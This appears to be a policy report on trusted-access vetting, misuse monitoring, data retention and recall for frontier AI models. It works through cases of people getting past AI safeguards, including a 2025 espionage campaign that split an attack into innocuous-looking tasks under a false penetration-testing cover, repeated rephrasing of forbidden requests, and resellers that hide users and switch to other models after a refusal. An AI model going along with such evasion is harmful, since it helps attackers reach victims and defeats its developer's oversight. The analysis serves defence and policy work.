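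Transfer records under the Select Agent Program let an inspector notice when a registered laboratory has four vials instead of the five it should have. If someone steals an AI company's model, the company still has its own copy, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The company therefore has to look for signs of copying, such as an unusual flow of data out of its network. Checking the people with access makes sense for both laboratories and AI companies.

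Benchtop synthesisers are a better guide to AI than chemicals, because both a synthesiser and a model can turn a design into many different results. But a synthesiser's maker keeps some influence because the machine needs reagents, repairs and authorisation. A downloaded model needs no supplies from its developer. It does need computer chips and electricity, but the chips are not used up and anyone can buy or rent them for other purposes. Shevlane calls protecting a model on the user's own computer an "uphill struggle", and it would be easier if the model needed regular supplies from its developer.

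Screening orders for synthetic DNA also has an advantage over controls on AI models. Mehta and Hopkins describe synthesis as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material. A supplier can check the order at that point whether the customer designed the sequence by hand, with a hosted AI model or with an open-weight one, and whether or not an AI company had vetted the customer for its biology models. The screening software has to recognise designs that do not closely resemble anything on a list, so NTI wants NIST to test it against AI-designed sequences. An AI-assisted attack on a computer network requires no comparable purchase that a supplier could refuse.

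## Vetting customers for the strongest AI models

DNA suppliers let most orders through and question the few customers who ask for something dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI handle requests about hacking and biology in a similar way. Most customers use the general models, and only people whose work triggers the classifiers need to apply to a trusted-access programme.

The companies need to know about the customer because an honest person and a criminal can make the same request. A penetration tester attacks a client's network, with the client's permission, to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester and the criminal may both want an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security hole. Only the tester has the client's permission, and the company can't confirm that from the request alone.

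### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to a small group of organisations, through an initiative to secure widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), independent researchers could apply to use the Mythos models from October 6, when the company relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The programme had previously offered one level of access, and only to the Opus and Sonnet models.

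Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules. Customers in all three tiers use the same models, including Mythos 5.2, but the tiers differ in which blocks Anthropic relaxes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it allows** | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
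| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Maximum users** | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Programmers who only want to review their own code or patch known flaws can use the general models without joining. A power company that wants to defend its network belongs in the lowest tier. Specialized Access is for teams that test such networks by attacking them, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government.

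Some requests stay off limits in every tier, including help with extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also leaves its biology blocks in place for security customers.

### Proof of identity and legitimate work

An individual applicant needs a passport or another government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie to compare with it. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access also describe their security work, accept the terms and confirm that they protect their accounts.

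These checks establish who is applying. They make it harder for someone Anthropic has removed to return under a new name, and they give investigators a starting point after an attack. They reveal little about what the applicant intends to do. A post by a security practitioner, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify each customer's identity, learn what activity is normal for that customer and examine riskier customers more closely.

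Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. An in-house team must show that its company runs a serious security programme, for example with a current audit certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it must supply professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

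A testing firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, describe its services publicly and employ at least two certified testers. It must also produce a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. A criminal can't quickly set up a front company that meets these requirements, though a patient one could buy an existing firm. The requirements also delay honest new firms.

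Anthropic asks for evidence it can confirm with a third party, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The FDA's fentanyl programme had weaker checks before 2020 because it relied on doctors' assurances about their patients.

Anthropic checks individual users much less than it checks organisations. Once it has approved a company, the company's administrator can add users without a new application. In the two higher tiers, these users must belong to the team named in the application, and the company must run background checks, but Anthropic takes the company's word that it does. The Federal Select Agent Program is stricter, since the FBI checks every person before they can work with a listed pathogen.

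An honest applicant can also fail vetting, for reasons given in an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic may be unable to confirm an organisation's identity, or may decide that its main business is not defence. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on. It also considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, so a firm's location can count against it even if it behaves well.

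### Account security and removal

A criminal who can't pass the checks might steal the account of a customer who has passed them. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password. Customers must also replace their API keys (the codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, even customers in the lowest tier will need a login method that a fake website cannot capture, and they will no longer be able to use long-lived keys.

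The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic relies on the customer's statement for some of this, but its software enforces other rules. On Anthropic's developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. If a Red Team customer exceeds the limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra people. These software checks work like the authorization number in iPLEDGE.

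Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Using the programme to serve outside customers without approval is one ground for removal. Under its general usage policy, Anthropic can also warn, slow down or suspend a user. It does not treat a blocked request as a violation in itself, so a tester who triggers a classifier during ordinary work has not necessarily broken a rule.

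Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can still use its general models and can apply again after seven days. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme also had three levels in May 2026, according to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The public got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for tasks such as analysing malicious software and testing patches. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was even more permissive but required stricter verification.

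OpenAI illustrated the difference with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the public version refused and offered to help check for vulnerable software. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable practice program to test it on. When the user then asked for an attack on a live website, the defenders' version refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and tested it on the practice program.

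The last request would be legitimate if the user owned the website and criminal if they had no permission. Knowing the user's name does not show which is true. OpenAI wrote that wider access would depend on greater confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have authorisation. It still blocked verified defenders from malicious activity, including stealing passwords and breaking into other people's systems.

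For vetted customers, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests, while Anthropic loosens the safeguards around its models. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. Both approaches mainly give customers permission to use abilities the public model already has. OpenAI has since developed GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic includes in a benchmark comparison with Mythos 5.2.

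OpenAI has also tightened its login rules. From June 1, individuals using its most permissive security models had to turn on extra account protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing, in which fake messages or websites are used to steal login details. OpenAI at first accepted passkeys stored in software. A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces the password, so the user has nothing to type into a fake website. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* reports that from September 1 all individual members needed a passkey stored on a hardware device. Yubico makes such devices and is OpenAI's partner, so it benefits from the rule.

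### Serving outside customers

Anthropic's approval normally covers only a company's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the relaxed models for clients must apply again for each service or product. Whether Anthropic will consider an application depends on how much control the client would have over the model.

A hospital that wants to find the weak points in its network could hire a firm whose employees direct Claude, review the results and hand over a report or repaired code. Anthropic calls this a managed service and accepts applications for it. The hospital never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output. The firm has to explain who operates the model and name a company officer who takes responsibility.

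The hospital could instead use a scanner that a software company has built on Claude. Hospital staff can start the scanner and change some settings, but they can't give the model their own instructions or read its unedited answers. This is a constrained product. In the first version of the October rules, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. It has since also opened applications for constrained products, but only for defensive work and only if the customer lets Anthropic keep the data.

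Anthropic does not yet allow an unconstrained product, which covers every other arrangement, such as a security assistant that takes instructions from the hospital's staff. The hospital might have the same good purpose in all three cases. Anthropic has started with the arrangements that let the end customer direct the model least, opening the managed service first and the constrained product second.

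In August, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is highest when a user has direct access to the model and can try to steer it towards harm. It considered the risk much lower when the user can receive only a specific result, such as a patch or a security alert. A person using a patching tool cannot ask the model behind it for an exploit.

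Anthropic itself sells a product of this kind, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code with a Mythos model and lists each flaw with its severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. If the customer wants to discuss a repair with a model, the only models available are those the customer could already use.

A managed service is like developer-operated deployment, except that an approved security firm takes the developer's place. The firm's employees can refuse a suspicious job in a way a scanner cannot. But they can also be careless or dishonest, and Anthropic must rely on them much as a drug manufacturer relies on certified clinics.

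Limited output can still be harmful. A list of flaws in a company's software would also help its attackers, and a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code the customer owns, and managed services may only examine systems the client owns or operates. Someone still has to verify ownership, which is difficult for open-source code because anyone can have a copy.

### Access for biologists

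Legitimate and harmful work also look alike in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives these examples to explain why the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic feared that someone developing a biological weapon could disguise the work as ordinary research.

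Professional biologists therefore had to use weaker models for much of the summer. In late August Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in its new Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives vetted scientists access to Mythos models with looser blocks on professional research and development. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, all other safeguards remain in place, so a biologist in the programme gets no extra help with hacking. Researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the programme.

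OpenAI offers organisations two routes to its models for biology. One gives vetted organisations its mainline models for legitimate biological work, and the other, GPT-Rosalind, is for organisations that need its most capable biology models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of the first. Applicants must prove their identity and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission.

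Much of this programme is a set of contractual duties that continue after approval. The organisation may use the models only for the research it described, such as vaccine development or the analysis of genetic data. It must put someone in charge of watching for misuse by insiders and give staff a way to report misconduct. If it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. False information on the form is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend the organisation without a refund. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over use that broke the terms.

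These duties give an honest institution good reason to supervise its staff. They would do little to deter someone who plans to disappear or who wants a weapon enough to risk a lawsuit. OpenAI limits this route to organisations, while Anthropic admits individuals to the lowest tier of its security programme. The difference makes sense because a security researcher can do useful work alone with a laptop, but most biologists need an organisation's laboratory.

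### A worked example of screening errors

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted-access programme, and 20 of them are malicious. If the company's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, it rejects 18 malicious applicants and 499 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly accurate check can reject far more legitimate applicants than malicious ones when malicious applicants are rare.

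The check rejects 18 of the 20 malicious applicants and 499 of the 9,980 honest ones. The share who are malicious falls from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,740 of those admitted, so the group is much safer. But more than 96% of the people rejected are honest, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

The company could add a second check for everyone who passed the first, and then a third. If each has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the others, the average results look like this:

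| Number of checks | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants rejected in total | Honest applicants the latest check rejects for each malicious one it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 499 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 973 | 263 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1,423 | 2,502 |

Each new check rejects almost as many honest applicants as the last one but has far fewer attackers left to find, and it takes up the time of people who pass. If the second check required two hours of paperwork, the 9,481 honest applicants would spend nearly 19,000 hours on it, or more than nine years of full-time work, to stop fewer than two attackers. That could still be worthwhile if one attacker could shut down a power grid, but probably not if the attacker could only deface a website.

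The table also overstates the benefit of extra checks. An attacker whose forged papers fooled the first reviewer will probably fool a second reviewer who looks at the same papers. The second check would then reject 474 more honest people without stopping any attackers. Checking a different kind of evidence, such as by calling a former client, would be more useful than reviewing the same papers again.

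Dividing access into tiers reduces the number of honest people wrongly rejected. Suppose that 500 of the 9,483 people admitted want to write exploits, including both attackers. If the company ran its second check only on those 500, it would wrongly reject about 25 honest people instead of 474, and would be just as likely to catch the attackers. The 25 could still use the lower tier. So could any rejected attackers, if the company did not realise they were attackers, which is a good reason to keep strong blocks in that tier.

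Letting people reapply admits more honest customers but also more attackers. If everyone rejected by the first check tried once more with the same odds, 474 of the 499 rejected honest applicants would get in. About two of the 18 rejected attackers would also get in, nearly doubling the number of attackers admitted. In practice, an honest applicant can often return with better documents, while an attacker can learn which lie failed.

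None of these checks stops someone who steals an approved account. If thieves took over one in every 1,000 honest accounts, about nine attackers would get in that way, compared with the two who passed the check. For a large programme, the rules on passkeys and expiring API keys may prevent more misuse than asking applicants another round of questions.

### Wrongful blocks and the companies' replies

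A classifier makes the same two kinds of mistake as a check on applicants, but it makes them on individual requests and affects people who never applied to a programme. Soon after Fable 5 launched, AI researchers objected to its switching to a weaker model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. OpenAI has had the same difficulty, and acknowledged when describing its special access for selected life-science institutions that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

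Anthropic replied that it had deliberately made the classifier cover many biology questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. People in other fields got the model sooner as a result, but biologists got weaker answers because of the safety margin.

On August 7 the company narrowed the margin. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and described harmless uses in more detail. It then retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology questions led to a switch to the weaker model about 85% less often. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, but questions about virology, toxicology and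 the design of molecules still went to the weaker model.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for cybersecurity. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, though not to write exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

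Anthropic also gave no starting point for either percentage. An 85% reduction could mean that wrongful blocks fell from 100 in every 1,000 harmless biology questions to 15, or from 10 to 1.5. The percentages don't measure how many harmful requests get through, which matters because a company can reduce wrongful blocks by blocking less of everything. Anthropic said the new biology classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but gave no rate. It tested the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 itself, had two outside organisations look for ways around them, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity bypass.

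Anthropic warns approved security customers that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows. It advises them to check that their administrator has switched on the access and that the task falls within their tier. A tester with a deadline may therefore spend weeks getting approval and still have to finish part of the job with another tool.

### Figures the companies have not published

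In the descriptions of their programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI do not say how many applicants they have had or what share they approve. They also omit how many approved users they have removed, how many accounts have been stolen, and how often vetted customers have misused a model. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can replace the invented numbers in the worked example with real ones. The Federal Select Agent Program, by contrast, reports how many people it has cleared and how many it has turned away.

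Approval rates alone would be hard to interpret, because a programme that accepts 95% of applicants might have careless reviewers or might attract honest people. It would help to know how many rejected applicants succeed when they reapply, since many of them were probably wrongly rejected the first time. To estimate how often reviewers approve people they should reject, an auditor could send in false applications and count how many the company accepts, much as a British newspaper once tested DNA suppliers by placing an order. For now, the main public clue to the size of Anthropic's programme is a notice that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

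## Monitoring: what the developer can see after release

Anthropic blocks less of what a penetration tester does once they pass its vetting, so it has to rely more on noticing misuse after it starts. It therefore requires everyone in its Cyber Verification Program to let it keep records of their use, unless their organisation has an exemption. It also monitors its unvetted customers, who are far more numerous.

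### One request through the monitoring chain

A customer might ask a hosted model to find out which computers on a company's network run outdated software. The customer could be the company's administrator preparing to install updates or an intruder choosing a way in.

The request comes from an account with an email address, a payment method and an internet connection. These details can reveal that a banned customer has come back or that one person runs hundreds of accounts, but not whether the account's owner is the one typing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company may demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve. The company bans accounts that fail to provide it.

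A classifier then checks the request and the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built the first version, which covered only biological weapons. Staff described forbidden, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained a language model to tell them apart. A classifier can stop a dangerous answer before the customer receives it, but it has to work quickly and use little computing power. The classifier would probably let the question about outdated software through.

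The developer next stores the request and the answer. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and they can include both the text and the classifier's result.

Slower programs search these records later. They can use more computing power than the classifier and so make fewer mistakes, but they run too late to block the answer. They also let the developer estimate how often the classifier misses something or blocks harmless work. Most importantly, they can compare many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If the customer who asked about outdated software also used a second account to test stolen passwords on the same network, a search across accounts could connect the two accounts.

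By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations it retains under this policy, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those that the programs have flagged. Every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators also follow up leads from outside the company, including public information and tips from partners. They work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is.

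When monitoring reveals misuse, the developer can warn the user, suspend the account or ban it. It can also alert victims, the authorities and other AI companies, and use what it learned to retrain the classifier. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of the discovery of a new jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards.

### Why one request reveals little about intent

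In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these profiles exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, who believed everyone on the apps was human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-playing or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. But the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, so an investigator who could see both that work and the conversations had a much better chance of recognising the scheme.

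Biology is even harder to monitor, because even a full record may not show what a researcher intends. Anthropic found two scientists using Claude to design or modify toxins, mostly for medical aims such as new painkillers. Its classifier let most of the work through because it is designed to keep known biological weapons away from novices, and these were experts working on new molecules. One of them told Claude to keep the names of the toxins vague in progress reports. Anthropic did not accuse either scientist of intending harm. It banned their accounts because they used Claude from a region it does not serve. It concluded that classifiers alone cannot make such work safe and that developers also need stored records and information about the user's institution.

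### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

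The group's members chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs for Claude. They told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked like routine technical work, and the group's software tracked how the jobs fitted together. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic estimated that the human operators had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

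The false story worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the campaign's peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than human hackers can work. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

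By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. It had used Claude to collect passwords, copy private data, sort the data by its value to an intelligence service and create backdoors. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Banning the accounts could not retrieve the data or close the backdoors, so the victims still had to secure their systems.

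Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. The company could see only what the group did with Claude, but its records let it reconstruct much of the operation and notify victims within days. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would have had no records to search.

### What the threat reports have found

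Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. One group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Members of a criminal network stole an API key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

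Some misuse is easy to notice because of its scale but still hard to stop. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to an attempt by the Chinese company Alibaba to distil Claude's abilities into its own models. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

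Only one case of misuse in the report, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may mean their safeguards work. For example, researchers who wanted help with dangerous bird flu experiments ended up using two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months of the reporting period, and the report could include only misuse that Anthropic had detected.

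Monitoring can also reveal activity that takes place elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned about those models only because one user pasted the reports into ChatGPT.

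These reports are better evidence of how people misuse AI than of how often they do it. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A separate analysis by Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but these were only the cases with enough detail to study. A rise in such numbers could mean misuse has increased or detection has improved. Companies also find it hard to measure the harm. OpenAI read scammers' messages suggesting they were making thousands of dollars a day, but could not confirm the figure.

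The companies also stand to benefit from what they publish. In its report, Anthropic accuses several competitors of copying its models and argues for the data retention it already requires. Its findings about resellers are more credible because Google and OpenAI have described similar evasion.

### The conflict with privacy

A hospital that asks a model to summarise patient records may not want the developer to keep a copy. Banks and law firms have similar duties of confidentiality. Many such customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer discards requests and answers after processing them. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can compare it with others later.

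On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering these terms for its strongest models. Anyone using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention, including customers who reached the models through a cloud company. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, AWS blocked requests to the two models until the customer explicitly agreed to share data with Anthropic. The rule didn't affect people with ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

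A 30-day record is long enough to cover the three weeks of attacks with the stolen key. It would not cover the start of a campaign spread over several months, unless Anthropic's systems flagged the early activity in time to preserve the records of it.

Many companies in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. OpenAI announced an alternative on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its system, Private Safety Processing, searches for patterns across a customer's exchanges while the records stay on computers the customer controls. If it finds something, OpenAI's staff see the type of activity and its severity but not the text. OpenAI can act on the alert, and a customer who disagrees can share the records in an appeal. OpenAI now lists the system among its options for business customers.

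Anthropic followed about two weeks later with a similar plan. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design it. Records can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends warnings to the customer. No one at Anthropic has to review them.

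Warning the customer should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the customer has good reason to act on the warning. It offers much less protection if the customer's managers are responsible for the misuse. The public would then depend on the customer much as California's DMV depended on Cruise to explain its video.

While Anthropic introduces the system, it is letting eligible companies use Fable with zero data retention for internal business. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the classifiers still apply, and the company can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. Anthropic made the 30-day rule so that it could search records across accounts, but for now some of the customers with the most sensitive work leave no such records. Bedrock does not yet let Anthropic's staff review safety warnings. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic admits vetted security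 customers there only if they are exempt from data retention.

OpenAI can also end zero retention for a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff can then read exchanges that its classifiers flag. But it promises to give the customer written notice first, which would also warn a customer who was misusing the model.

### Where hosted monitoring fails

A developer's records are much less useful if the developer does not know who is using an account. Resellers buy access in bulk, often with false identities or stolen cards, and pass on requests from people the developer would turn away. Anthropic found that one apparent user was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the family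 of viruses that includes smallpox. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar services that register accounts automatically and keep switching between them.

One case from May 2026 combined several of these problems. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. The platform disguised its users' location and sent their requests through a service with zero data retention. If Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

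The classifier had blocked the original request. After a wider investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told the authorities and the other AI companies involved. But the operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through new consumer subscriptions under different identities. Meanwhile, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no records.

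Splitting a task among models from different developers hides it even when nobody uses a false name, because each developer sees only its own part and may have no reason to investigate. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third model to make pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of such cases, including propagandists who used ChatGPT to write instructions for another company's video model. Companies can share what they find, as Anthropic did in both the dating and grant cases, but one of them has to notice something first.

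Monitoring is more complicated when a customer uses Claude through Amazon or Google, where the stored record stays with the cloud company. Anthropic applies the same classifiers everywhere, but its later monitoring works somewhat differently on each platform. As the Bedrock example shows, a missing feature can prevent a human from checking a warning.

### What remains visible when people run copies

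Solaiman and colleagues write that models people run on their own hardware are harder to monitor than hosted ones, or impossible to monitor. The developer therefore has to learn about misuse from other evidence.

Download counts are the quickest data to obtain. A website that distributes weights can count downloads of each file, which gives a rough idea of a model's popularity. But one download may serve a whole company, and an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times. The count also misses copies that users pass on themselves, and it doesn't show what anyone does with the model.

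Cloud providers know more, because many people rent computers to run large models. A provider knows who pays the bill and how much computing power they use, and it can respond if a victim traces an attack to its machines. It usually does not see the requests a customer sends to a model running there, unless it runs the model itself and sells access. A user who wants to hide their requests can choose another provider or buy the hardware.

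Other evidence comes from the harm itself. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had prepared an attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration program. Google did not think they had used its own model, Gemini, but the code's textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and invented severity score suggested that a language model had written it. Google told the program's maker about the flaw, and may have prevented the attack. It did not need anyone's chat records to do this, but it could not identify the user from the style of the code. Criminals can also remove such clues once they know about them.

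In another case from the same report, a malicious Android app sent descriptions of the victim's screen to Gemini, which returned instructions on where to tap. Because the app depended on Google's servers, Google could disable the accounts and other resources behind it. If the app had used a model stored on the phone or on the criminals' own server, Google could not have cut off its access to the model.

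Researchers can also download an open-weight model and study it in ways that few hosts allow. They can test whether it helps with dangerous tasks, check how easily they can remove its safeguards, and look for altered versions that people have posted online. Such studies can reveal a danger before anyone exploits it, but they measure what the model can do rather than how people use it. A survey of users would miss most people who have something to hide.

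| | What people can observe | Who observes it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted AI** | Requests, answers and account details, unless the contract forbids keeping them | The developer, and sometimes the cloud company or customer | Seconds for a single request, days or weeks for a pattern |
| **Open-weight AI** | Downloads, test results and harm that comes to light | Download sites, researchers, cloud providers and victims | Immediately for downloads, but late or never for misuse |
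| **Robotaxi fleets** | Sensor recordings, mileage, faults and crashes | The operator, then regulators | Almost immediately for the operator, later for regulators |
| **Cars sold to drivers** | Wireless data, driver attention and some crashes | The manufacturer, police and courts | From minutes to months |
| **Restricted medicines** | Prescriptions, required tests and reported side effects | Doctors, pharmacies, manufacturers and the FDA | Before each supply for some tests, months or years for harm |

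## Recall: withdrawing or repairing a system already in use

A developer that catches one customer misusing its model can ban that customer. If the fault lies in the model, the developer has to change or withdraw the system for everyone. Companies and regulators use the word "recall" for several different actions:

- Switching off stops the system, either for everyone or for one group of users.
- Replacing a version puts a repaired system, or an older one that worked, in place of the faulty one.
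- Narrowing keeps the system running but rules out the tasks or conditions in which it fails, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways.
- Collecting copies means getting back or destroying every example of the product that customers hold.

A developer that hosts its model can repair or withdraw it without collecting copies from users. A car with a defective part has to go to a workshop, even if its maker can update the software remotely. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version, but each user decides whether to install it.

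### Harm after a fault is known

The harm that follows the discovery of a fault depends on how much damage each faulty unit does and how long it keeps running. For each month after the discovery, multiply the harm rate per unit by the number of faulty units still in use, then add up the months:

H = Σ h × N(t)

Here h is the average number of harmful incidents per unit per month, and N(t) is the number of faulty units running in month t. A unit can be a car, a customer's account or a downloaded copy of a model.

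Suppose 100,000 units are in use when the developer learns of a fault, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident in any month. With every unit running, there are about 100 incidents a month. These invented numbers give very different totals for three kinds of product:

| Product and response | Incidents in the first 18 months | Incidents in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, switched off after 12 hours | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 2 |
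| Physical product, 70% of units repaired over 18 months | 1,170 | 2,430 |
| Downloaded copies that never stop | 1,800 | 6,000 |

The middle row assumes that repairs proceed at a steady pace, work perfectly and end after 18 months. An average of 65,000 unrepaired units are running during that time, so repairing 70% of all units prevents only 35% of the incidents in those 18 months. The remaining 30,000 units then cause 30 incidents a month until their owners scrap them.

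The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because people lose interest in old models. If 5% of the remaining users stopped using the model each month, the copies would cause about 1,200 incidents in 18 months, about the same number as in the physical recall. But someone who uses a model for harm has less reason to stop, especially if newer models have stronger safeguards.

Switching systems off and collecting copies reduce N, the number of faulty units. Narrowing what a system can do reduces h, the harm each unit does. Replacing a version helps only if the new one is safer, which the developer may not know until people have used it for a while.

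### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

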